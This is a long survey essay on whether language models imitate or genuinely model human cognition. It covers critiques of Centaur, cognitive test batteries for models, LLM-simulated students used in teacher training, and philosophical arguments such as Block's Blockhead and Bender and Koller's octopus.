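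Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a harsher test on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In the first condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each round. In the second, they kept only the keys the participant had pressed. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time the symbol that precedes a choice appeared, "no matter what follows or precedes it". They reasoned that if Centaur understood the tasks, its predictions should fall to about chance in the first two conditions, and it should always answer J in the third.

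| Text given to Centaur | Against the specialised models | Against Centaur with the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions removed | Better on all four tasks | Worse on all four |
| Misleading order | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
| Key presses only | Better on two of the four | Worse on all four |

With the instructions missing or misleading, Centaur also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the misleading order as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The order was to output J, and Liu and Ding scored Centaur on how well it predicted the participants' choices, correct or not.)

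The most damaging result came from giving Centaur only the key presses, as a string of letters. On two tasks it still predicted people better than models designed for those tasks, so a good score on those two tasks is poor evidence that Centaur understands them. Testing it on new participants doesn't solve the problem, because new people probably repeat and alternate keys in much the same way as the old ones. Ding made this point to Live Science, comparing Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers.

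The other two conditions are weaker evidence. Even without instructions, the gardening record shows which tree the participant saw, which key they pressed, and how many points the other key would have earned, so an attentive reader could work out the task. Liu and Ding added the misleading order to deal with this, but Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict participants, not to obey instructions. If a participant has orders always to press J but presses another key in four of the first ten rounds, we should conclude that he is ignoring the order and predict his next choice from what he has done so far. The first choice of each session would be a fairer test, because the record would not yet show any disobedience.

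Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions about the critique when it published its article. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme survives, because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text. But he thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof. That seems right, since anyone who now cites Centaur's scores as evidence of human-like thinking should first show how much of the score remains without the contribution of key-pressing habits.

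### Can Centaur take the participant's place?

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them for a whole session. Suppose a player chooses slot machine A for 50 rounds and then, because the machines' payouts have changed, B for another 50. A program that always predicts a repeat gets 98 of her last 99 choices right. But if the program plays the game by itself and starts with A, it will choose A every round, even after the payouts change.

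Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself. In one game, players choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. But Namazova and colleagues ran the same game, looked at how choices changed over time, and found that Centaur played differently from people. People explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they find. Centaur didn't, and its choices didn't improve over the rounds as people's did.

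In another game, which machine was better changed halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all, while the original Llama adapted more clearly despite making worse predictions. The researchers compared them with a simple learning model, not with people. They also gave Centaur the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Players must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

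### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that even if Centaur became a perfect substitute for participants, it would model behaviour but not cognition, because it doesn't propose any mental mechanisms. They point out that a theory of cognition has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed. Centaur could learn to predict people whose memory worked that way if they were in its training data, so its success with real people does little to explain why their memory doesn't. Science (2025) reported critics' related complaint that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times.

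Some of Orr and colleagues' other points are less convincing. They suggest that Centaur could have memorised the choices in its data, because it has 7,000 times as many weights as there are choices. But Binz and colleagues trained only the added weights, about 105 million, or ten per choice, which is still a lot. A stronger objection is that nobody has given the text versions of the experiments to people. The original participants often looked at pictures and had to respond quickly, whereas Centaur read a transcript, so a difference between them may come from the format.

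*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes to Binz and colleagues the idea that replicating behaviour indicates some underlying cognitive alignment. Binz and colleagues are more cautious in their published conclusion, where they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. They also give an example of how prediction can help explain behaviour. In an experiment from Psych-101, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated good or bad. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the explanation that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties.

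Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and compared its fit with Centaur's. On their measure, which penalizes extra parameters, lower scores are better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised formula, which always weighed both considerations, scored 71.7. This is a contribution to psychology, but the explanation is in the revised formula. The comparison with Centaur showed that the first formula had missed something predictable.

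### The same effects with different errors

Centaur's match with people is hard to interpret because it was trained on human choices. This is less of a problem for general-purpose language models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with openly available weights and compared their results with those of people in earlier studies. The table shows some of the averages.

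| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters wrongly called a match | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Extra errors when a word conflicts with its colour | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Nine digits repeated correctly | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Three digits correctly reversed | 96.1% | 61.1% |
| False recognition of words related to a studied list | 76.5% | 45.1% |

The letters come from the 2-back task, in which a player has to say whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter but not the one two places earlier. Both people and models said "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters. But the models also said "match" to a third of the ordinary letters, and they said it only 5 percentage points more often to true matches than to lures, compared with 37 points for people. Testing only for the lure effect would have missed these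 differences and made the models look human-like.

The digit task shows how a test's format can create a gap between models and people. The numbers stayed in the models' context, so repeating nine of them was closer to copying than to remembering. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people on the text versions, so some of the other gaps may also come from the format.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested people as well as models on their adapted tasks. In one task, which only 11 people took, players searched for tokens hidden in boxes and had to avoid boxes they had already ruled out. People scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so the little difficulty they had was mostly with remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored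 close to zero on the hardest picture version. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. A model and a person could get the same total score on this task for different reasons.

Hou and colleagues also compared confidence. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, a person's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 71% of the time, and a model's about 57% (ties count as half). For the models' output probabilities, the figure was 76% in the 41 models where the researchers could read them for enough questions. So most of the models had usable information about which answers were right, but their stated confidence didn't reflect it well.

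When the researchers asked for a low or high bet on each answer instead, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time and always bet low. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, so always betting low probably has little to do with caution.

### Do the tests belong together?

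Psychologists group such tasks by the ability they are supposed to measure. Hou and colleagues used five groups: working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning, and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). If these groups correspond to abilities in models, a model's score on one working-memory task should help predict its score on another, beyond what its overall performance predicts.

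To test this, the researchers left out one family of models at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, and predicted its score on each task from its general performance on the other 12. Then they added its scores on tasks from the same group to the prediction. This reduced the error by only 3%, with a 95% interval from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% of these did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

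This doesn't prove that models have no working memory, or that the groups are as arbitrary as random ones. The human scores also fit the groups less neatly than the labels suggest. In a sample of 345 people who did five of the tasks, scores within a group were somewhat more closely related than scores from different groups, but the difference between people and models wasn't statistically significant. Still, we can't assume that a model with a high score on one of these "working memory" tasks will do well on the others. The models' general performance correlated strongly with their size (about 0.80). Kearns found the same problem in a public ranking of models.

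### Are larger models more like people?

In CogBattery, larger models were better at many tasks but did not consistently perform more like people. The nine models with at least 27 billion weights were much nearer the human level for extra errors in the colour task, but remained well above it for false matches in the 2-back task. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of all models scored over one standard deviation from the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, only about 32% of people are that far from the average.

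In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer improvement. The group, which includes some of Centaur's creators, converted 258 experiments on everyday reasoning into a format that works for both people and models. They tested 50 models, including commercial ones, released between April 2024 and April 2026. Larger and newer models matched people's average answers better, though the gains were slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. The best models accounted for 59% of the variation in those averages on text experiments, 58% on image experiments and 43% on video experiments. The corresponding figures for how well one half of the participants matched the other half were 93%, 95% and 92%.

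The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues tested different models on different tasks, and used squared correlations, which ignore some kinds of error. If a model rated every culprit in a set of stories 20 points more blameworthy than people did, its ratings would correlate perfectly with theirs, but CogBattery's measure would count the 20 points as distance from people. So a model's ranking of cases can become more like people's without its answers becoming equally close to theirs.

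### A thousand runs are not a thousand people

Because repeated runs of one model share the same weights, they are an even worse substitute for a group of people when researchers compare scores across several tasks. Suppose that the score of person *i* on task *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *m*ⱼ is the average for the task, *a*ᵢ is the person's general ability and *e*ᵢⱼ is luck on the day. People with high ability tend to do well on every task. If ability and luck vary equally, the correlation between any two tasks is 0.5. Now replace the people with separate runs of one model. Every run has the same *a*, so only luck varies and the correlation is zero, even if the model's average score on every task is exactly human. Running the model a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of how that one model behaves, but says nothing about how abilities vary together in a population.

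Models' answers also often vary by the wrong amount. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times on every trial and found that its answers varied too little to represent the spread of human opinion. They therefore had the models predict the distribution of people's answers, which tests how well a model predicts human differences rather than whether its own answers differ in the same way. Other models' answers vary too much. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro three times under identical conditions on the easy picture version of the box game, and its scores averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38.

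Centaur is a partial exception, because each run builds on its own earlier choices, so a chance difference at the start can grow into a lasting style. In one planning task, people ranged from repeating rewarded choices to planning ahead, and Binz and colleagues found a similar range among Centaur's runs. But each text in Psych-101 covers one participant in one experiment, so Centaur had little opportunity to learn whether people who plan ahead in one task also remember more digits in another. The researchers list individual differences among the data they have neglected.

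CogBattery compares 54 models with real differences in ability, but these differences don't have the same causes as those between people. The models range in size from 0.36 billion to 141 billion weights. Models that did well at repeating digits also tended to do well at naming colours, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with only 0.06 in people. Many of the models are also closely related, so Hou and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the 23 model families instead of treating each model as an independent participant.

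All this makes it hard to say what a human-like profile of scores would look like. Hardly anyone is average at everything, so even the obvious target, the average person, is unusual. If scores on 13 tasks were unrelated and followed bell curves, fewer than one person in 100 would score within one standard deviation of the average on all of them. A model that did so would match the human averages very well but be unlike almost every participant.

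## What happens when a model is told to imitate a learner?

For most of the behaviour described so far, we don't know whether the model is imitating people. We can be much surer that it is when a developer tells it to play a pupil who makes mistakes, gets confused and then learns. The model could usually have given the right answer from the start, so its confusion is a performance. If performed learning differs from real learning, the differences might help us recognise imitation elsewhere.

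The main practical use of simulated pupils is training teachers. *TutorUp* (Pan, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for volunteers who teach Mexican children online, often with no teaching experience and only three hours of training. GPT-4o plays pupils who are bored, tired or afraid of making mistakes. Sixteen novice tutors rated the system more effective than a version without simulated pupils. However, a simulated pupil can be useful for practice without being much like a real one.

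### Knowing too much for the part

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the basic difficulty the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be as capable as possible, then ask it to behave like someone who knows less. The model can't "unknow" how to solve a problem, so its mistakes tend to be superficial departures from an expert's solution, whereas a pupil's often come from a stable misunderstanding.

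Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in every column, so they think 182 − 125 is 63 instead of 57. Yuan and colleagues would expect a simulated child with this misconception to make the same mistake wherever it applies, so she should answer 56 for 91 − 47 instead of 44. Her explanations should reflect the same misconception throughout the conversation. She should also get 68 − 25 right, because it requires no borrowing. A model that answers 63 to the first problem but 44 to the second isn't imitating this child, even though its first answer matches hers.

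Researchers avoided this problem in older simulations by writing the faulty rule into the program, which then produced the mistakes. These programs took a lot of work to build and were of little use outside narrow subjects. Language models can talk about almost any subject, but nothing ties their replies to a particular state of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues want developers to state what a simulated pupil knows, what causes its mistakes and how teaching changes it.

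Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. People also face the same paradox to some extent. A teacher who plays a pupil can't forget how to subtract either, but she can apply the wrong rule on purpose. So knowing the answer doesn't make it impossible to imitate a learner well, and we need measurements to find out how well models do it.

### Too many right answers

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 real online chats in which tutors helped middle-school pupils with a maths problem. A model read a chat up to a certain point and wrote the pupil's next message, which the researchers compared with the real one.

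When told to behave like a student, GPT-4.1 gave too many right answers. It matched the real student on whether the answer was right or wrong 59% of the time, mainly because most of the students' answers were right too. When the student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% of the time. Giving it a summary of how the student had behaved in that same chat raised this to 19%. Small Llama models trained on other chats reached 5–8% without a summary.

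The models also failed to match the pupils' style. Real pupils wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven, even when given a real chat as an example. When a tutor asked one pupil if they were happy to enter their answer, the pupil wrote "yes", whereas GPT-5 mini's reply was "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Models that were only prompted also went off topic less often than pupils did.

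The score for matching mistakes is low partly because the task is hard. Even a good teacher can't always guess from a few lines of chat which mistake a child will make next, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulator would score. The excess of right answers is better evidence, because a simulator could match the children's overall rate of right answers without predicting what any particular child will do.

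Other studies also found models outperforming students on ordinary tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) reports that strong models beat the average student in every school grade. Telling a model which grade to imitate changed its score, but no combination of model and prompt matched students across subjects and grades. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that they often solved questions that students find hard, even when playing a weak student.

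*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Its simulated classes predicted how hard maths questions were for real students, with correlations of up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. But the simulated and real students' most common wrong answers matched on only 31–47% of questions, not much better than chance. Predicting difficulty also doesn't require thinking like a student, since an experienced examiner can tell which questions many pupils will fail.

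### What teachers notice

In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), fifteen trainee teachers practised on "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader who had to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. They complained that he was sometimes "talking too much" or "being too smart". The researchers then made three improved versions, one of them further trained on what real children had said in lessons and chats. Eight trainees and researchers tried all three and found the one trained on children's words realistically brief, like a pupil who "isn't super into it". The other two often answered "I don't know", which three of the eight found inconsistent, particularly when Josh already knew the answer.

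For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (2025), Martynova, Macina and colleagues interviewed teachers who had tutored simulated students. The teachers found the students' language too complex throughout and their emotional responses lacking, according to *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026).

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues studied whether a simulated student stays in character. They told five models to play students with few, some or many traits associated with ADHD, a condition that affects attention and impulse control. Each student talked about the school day with a friend, played by another model, for nine turns. After every third turn, the student filled in a questionnaire about itself, and three other models, which weren't told which character the student was meant to be, rated its last three turns. The questionnaire and the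 ratings were both scored from 0 to 36.

In free conversation, the ratings of simulated students with many traits fell by 4 points from the first three turns to the last three, while their descriptions of themselves hardly changed. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that these students may become more focused and compliant because the model's training rewarded such replies, but they didn't test this. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the free conversations may have moved away from situations in which poor attention shows, as they might with a real pupil. This fits their results, because the ratings fell by only 0.1 points when fixed questions kept bringing the conversation back to lessons, group work and homework.

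The gap between how models rate themselves and how they behave is more revealing. In a separate experiment, models told only "You are a student" rated their own ADHD traits at 18.2, about the same as models playing a student with some of those traits. Raters who read the models' accounts of a school day gave them 4.4. People also tend to report more of these traits than observers see, and an ordinary account of a school day gives raters little evidence. Even so, a model's answers to a questionnaire about itself are clearly a poor guide to how it will behave when playing a role.

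### Learning without being taught

If a misconception is holding a pupil back, she should improve most when the teacher addresses it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated pupils do. They gave each model a maths problem and a pupil's wrong answer, and told it to play that pupil. The teacher's feedback then addressed the misconception behind the answer (targeted), addressed a different misconception in the same area of maths (misaligned), or only said that the answer was wrong (generic). They calculated

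selective flip score = *F*ₜ − (*F*ₘ + *F*g)/2,

where *F*ₜ, *F*ₘ and *F*g are the shares of pupils who switched to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A pupil who learned only from the targeted feedback would score 1, and one who responded equally to everything would score 0. The table gives results for three of the seven models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
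|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |

The simulated pupils corrected their mistakes almost as often when the teacher explained the wrong thing. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. Do and colleagues conclude that the models respond to any correction by ceasing to play the pupil and solving the problem.

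The test was somewhat unfair because the researchers didn't tell the models which misconception to imitate. Different reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer, as *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) emphasises, so the models had to guess. The researchers also didn't test real pupils, some of whom would find their mistake after hearing only "try again". Still, it's hard to believe that 92% of pupils with a real misconception would find it that way.

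Qwen3-4B also appeared in Lee's experiment, where it corrected only 43% of its own wrong answers after a plain objection. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the gap is what we should expect if the model could solve the arithmetic all along and was never confused by it.

Do and colleagues then trained models to be more selective. First they used example replies, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which pupils learned from targeted feedback but otherwise kept their answer, pushed back or became confused. This raised the score by as much as 0.56. They also tried reinforcement learning. After targeted feedback, a model earned 1 for switching to the right answer and −1 for anything else. After the other two kinds, it earned −0.5 for switching to the right answer and 0.5 for anything else. If the three kinds are equally common, the expected reward is

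⅓(2*F*ₜ − 1) + ⅓(½ − *F*ₘ) + ⅓(½ − *F*g) = ⅔[*F*ₜ − (*F*ₘ + *F*g)/2],

or exactly two-thirds of the selective flip score. So developers can train a model directly for the pattern that the test looks for, including pushback and confusion at the right moments.

### A simulator for each student

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. One person's records are usually too few to train a model. The typical learner in their collection of English essays, for example, had written only three. They therefore first trained Qwen3-4B on the combined records of 100 or 200 other people in the same field, so that it learned common mistakes and how answers change after guidance. They then trained a separate copy on each person's records.

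They scored each simulator in two ways. Fidelity is how well it matches that person's responses to new problems, such as the move a player actually made. Guidance responsiveness is how often it gives the correct response after reading a tutor's comment on the person's mistake. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but fidelity means something different in each field, so scores can only be compared within a row.

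| Score | GPT-5.4 playing the student | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, chess | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Fidelity, English | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Fidelity, maths | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Responsiveness, chess | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Responsiveness, English | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Responsiveness, maths | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim predicted individual chess players' moves better than Maia2, a program built to predict the moves of players at a given level. In one position where three players had chosen three different moves, StudentSim reproduced each one, while Maia2 predicted the same move for all three players. The gain in maths was small.

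The second score doesn't measure whether the simulator learns as the student does, because it compares the simulator's new response with the correct one, not with the student's next response. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the tutor's comments, so the students never saw them. A simulator that corrected itself after every comment would get a perfect score, though no student does that. The test also includes no irrelevant comments, so the score can't show whether the simulator learned from the guidance or made the kind of indiscriminate correction that Do and colleagues found.

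Yang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted a simulated student that could train a tutor, and a student who ignores all guidance is no use for that. They rewarded a chess tutor when its advice improved the simulated student's move. Chess players judged 90.5% of this tutor's comments free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% when GPT-5.4 played the student during training and 75.7% without this stage of training. But only the StudentSim version of the reward also checked whether the tutor described the board correctly and used the intended teaching style. Those checks may have improved accuracy more than the simulated student did.

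### Imitating how one person thinks

A model may imitate someone's mistakes or phrases well and still miss how they approach a new problem. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested for this difference using the published work of 217 AI researchers. They set aside each researcher's papers on their most recent topic, then asked models to reason about the problems in those papers as the researcher would, with different material in the prompt. Because the topic was new, copying favourite methods or phrases from the earlier papers shouldn't be enough.

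GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored the results from 1 to 5 on several measures. The table shows how well the models' starting assumptions fitted the researcher's usual way of framing problems.

| Material in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | 3.03 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Another researcher's papers | 2.74 | 3.54 | 4.08 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.02 | 3.78 | 4.26 |
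| The researcher's papers on the new topic | 3.55 | 4.10 | 4.51 |
| The researcher's actual reasoning | 3.77 | 4.27 | 4.64 |

The models did better with the right researcher's earlier papers than with someone else's, and Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models can imitate an individual's behaviour. But on this measure, only GPT-5.1 did better with the right researcher's papers than with none. For the other two models, the difference seems to arise because the wrong researcher's papers made their results worse.

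Three doctoral students also rated 100 outputs from each condition they checked. With papers on earlier topics, they judged that GPT-5.1 had reproduced the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases and only imitated past work in 51%. In most of the rest, it had tried to reproduce the thinking and failed. With papers on the new topic, its success rate was 4%. The success rates for another model, Qwen3-235B, were 0% and 1%.

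These rates are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how the students would have rated the researchers' real new papers. A person's way of thinking may seldom be recognisable when the subject changes, especially in an introduction that colleagues and reviewers helped shape. The students also agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

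When Gu and colleagues trained one Llama model on all the researchers' papers, its word overlap with the real reasoning rose from 22.1 to 28.0, but its score for starting assumptions fell from 3.03 to 2.81. Training can therefore make a model sound more like researchers even as it becomes worse at framing problems the way a particular researcher would.

### What a poor performance can tell us

Simulated pupils often learn things that nobody has taught them, which is a sign that they are acting. We can look for the same sign when nobody has asked a model to act. Marco and Stylianides showed ChatGPT how to double a rectangle before asking it to double a triangle. They could repeat the conversation with an equally long explanation of unrelated geometry. If ChatGPT did just as well, the lesson about the rectangle wasn't what helped it.

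That wouldn't prove that ChatGPT was only imitating a learner. It might already have been able to double the triangle, just as a pupil can often correct a careless slip without being taught anything. The sign is more informative when the learner has first failed several similar problems that it had good reason to try to get right.

We learn even less if the sign is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of performed learning shows the sign and 20% of real learning does. Its absence then multiplies the odds that the learning is real by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If developers train their simulators until only 25% of performances show the sign, its absence multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. The training by Do and colleagues has already made performed learning harder to spot in this way.

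A simulated pupil can be recognized as a simulation because the model knows more than the character it is playing. But a chatbot in ordinary use that gets a hard problem wrong usually isn't hiding the answer, so it may well improve only when the teaching is good. It could improve by learning much as a person does, or by continuing the text of a lesson in which the next answer is usually better.

A model's failure to play a stubborn pupil also doesn't show that its usual pushback is genuine. A man who does a bad Scottish accent may still have learned his everyday accent at drama school, and a chatbot's everyday manner is also partly a product of training.

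## Can a model imitate and think at once, and what test could tell?

A language model simulating a pupil imitates one because someone has told it to. When a chatbot defends an answer in an ordinary conversation, nobody has told it to imitate, and it isn't obvious what "only imitating" would mean. Before designing a test to settle the question, we need to know what each side claims and whether both could be right.

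### The case for imitation

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land but is very good at spotting patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It manages small talk well. Then the woman at the other end writes that an angry bear is chasing her, and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

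A current chatbot would probably give the woman sensible advice, since people have written a lot about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that she supplies the meaning when she reads the advice. Their argument is also limited in scope. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that they use "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings, whereas developers also train today's chatbots on ratings of their replies, and often on pictures.

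A more important gap for pushback is that the octopus might work out which of two bridges is probably older, from several reports of differing reliability, without knowing what a bridge is. So even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, a model's pushback could still depend on something that works like confidence.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues suggest instead that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then talk about what the character believes without attributing the belief to the model. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has normally chosen an object, but a chatbot that writes the same words may not have. If we go back and have it reveal the object again, it may name a different one that also fits all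 its earlier answers.

"I stand by what I said" could be empty in the same way, but we can check by sampling the model's answer repeatedly before anyone objects. A model that gives the same answer 99 times out of 100 has something closer to a settled view than one that gives it 55 times. Shanahan's description also leaves open how the model plays its part. It could follow the usual course of such scenes, or track the evidence and work out what a sensible character would conclude.

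Some linguists dispute the comparison with people. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, ten times per sentence. Half the sentences were grammatical. The models were right only 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time, so they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers between repetitions. The 80 people who judged the same sentences did far better. Dentella and colleagues argue that someone who has learned a rule applies it consistently. They also argue that a model whose writing resembles ours is not a theory of human language until it accounts for the differences too.

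The principle is sound and applies to pushback and learning too, but the evidence is weaker. All three models are now outdated, and the researchers used the default settings, which usually draw words at random, so this randomness may have caused some of the inconsistency in the answers. A yes-or-no question also mixes knowledge of grammar with a tendency to say yes. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it would avoid both the randomness and the bias toward yes.

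### The case for cognition

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat the idea that a model just retrieves stored answers as a null hypothesis, to keep until the evidence refutes it. The idea deserves consideration because networks of this general kind can memorise millions of randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn. But Millière and Buckner argue that models also blend patterns from their training text into new text, which retrieval doesn't explain.

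They look for a better explanation in the second part of their survey, which covers what researchers have found inside models. One of their main examples is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the context reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head finds the earlier "cat" and makes the word that followed it, "sat", more probable as the next word. It matches words within the context, so it doesn't rely only on which words usually go together in the training text. Induction heads appear even in very small models.

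Millière and Buckner also reject the common argument that a model can't have a given capacity because it only predicts the next word. They call this the re-description fallacy. Saying that a model predicts words describes its task but not how it does the task internally, just as saying that a chess player moves pieces doesn't explain how the player chooses the moves.

The cognition account gets its philosophical support mainly from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, confidence is a state that rises with supporting evidence and falls with opposing evidence, and that makes its owner more willing to answer and less willing to back down. If something in a model does all this, it is confidence, whatever it consists of. Functionalism is stricter than behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave. Block's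 *Troubles with Functionalism* explains that functionalists think behaviourists attribute minds to things that don't have them.

Neither argument shows that a model weighs objections. An induction head only copies, and functionalism describes what to look for in a model without showing that it is there.

### A machine with every answer written down

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against judging a system by its behaviour alone, using an imaginary machine that philosophers now call Blockhead.

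A large team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, perhaps giving the machine's side the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha. When a user types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the stored conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence. When the user replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on for the hour.

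This machine would push back whenever Aunt Bertha would, learn a card game as she would, and get confused in the same places. Nobody could tell it from her by testing its conversation within the hour. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer wrote every clever remark. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only passes each one's moves to the other.

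Two replies deny that the inner process is what matters. Daniel Dennett held that we attribute beliefs to a system in order to predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. We assume that the system has certain beliefs and goals, and work out what it would then be rational for it to do. According to an abstract of his in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*, any system we can predict this way is an intentional system "whatever its innards". But he thought beliefs were more than a convenience for the observer. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and argues that they would miss real patterns in our behaviour if they never thought of us as having beliefs. *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes Dennett calling Block's machine a "fantasy".

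*Behaviorism and psychologism* gives a more strictly behaviourist reply, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its inner processes. Block had already considered one such possible defect, that a machine with old recordings couldn't discuss the latest news, and answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to the role of the programmers. If thinking people made up the replies, we naturally credit those people with the intelligence. The paper therefore excludes tables made this way and concludes that we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the remaining ones are intelligent.

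It is fair to call the machine a fantasy. Block quotes an objector who allows for 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, which makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations. The weights of a model like Llama 3.1 70B take up about 10¹² bits. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) claims that even a table for a domain just large enough to be linguistically interesting is physically impossible. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a *definition* of intelligence as good conversation. It doesn't show that good conversation is poor *evidence* of intelligence, because a machine that can't exist can't be the explanation for anything we actually observe.

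So a language model isn't Blockhead. But Block also mentions a hybrid with a small store of conversations and a bag of tricks. He models the tricks on Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which looked for words like "father" and answered with a suitable question. This hybrid could fit in a computer, and it is much closer to what sceptics suspect today, which is a great deal of memorised text plus shortcuts that work most of the time.

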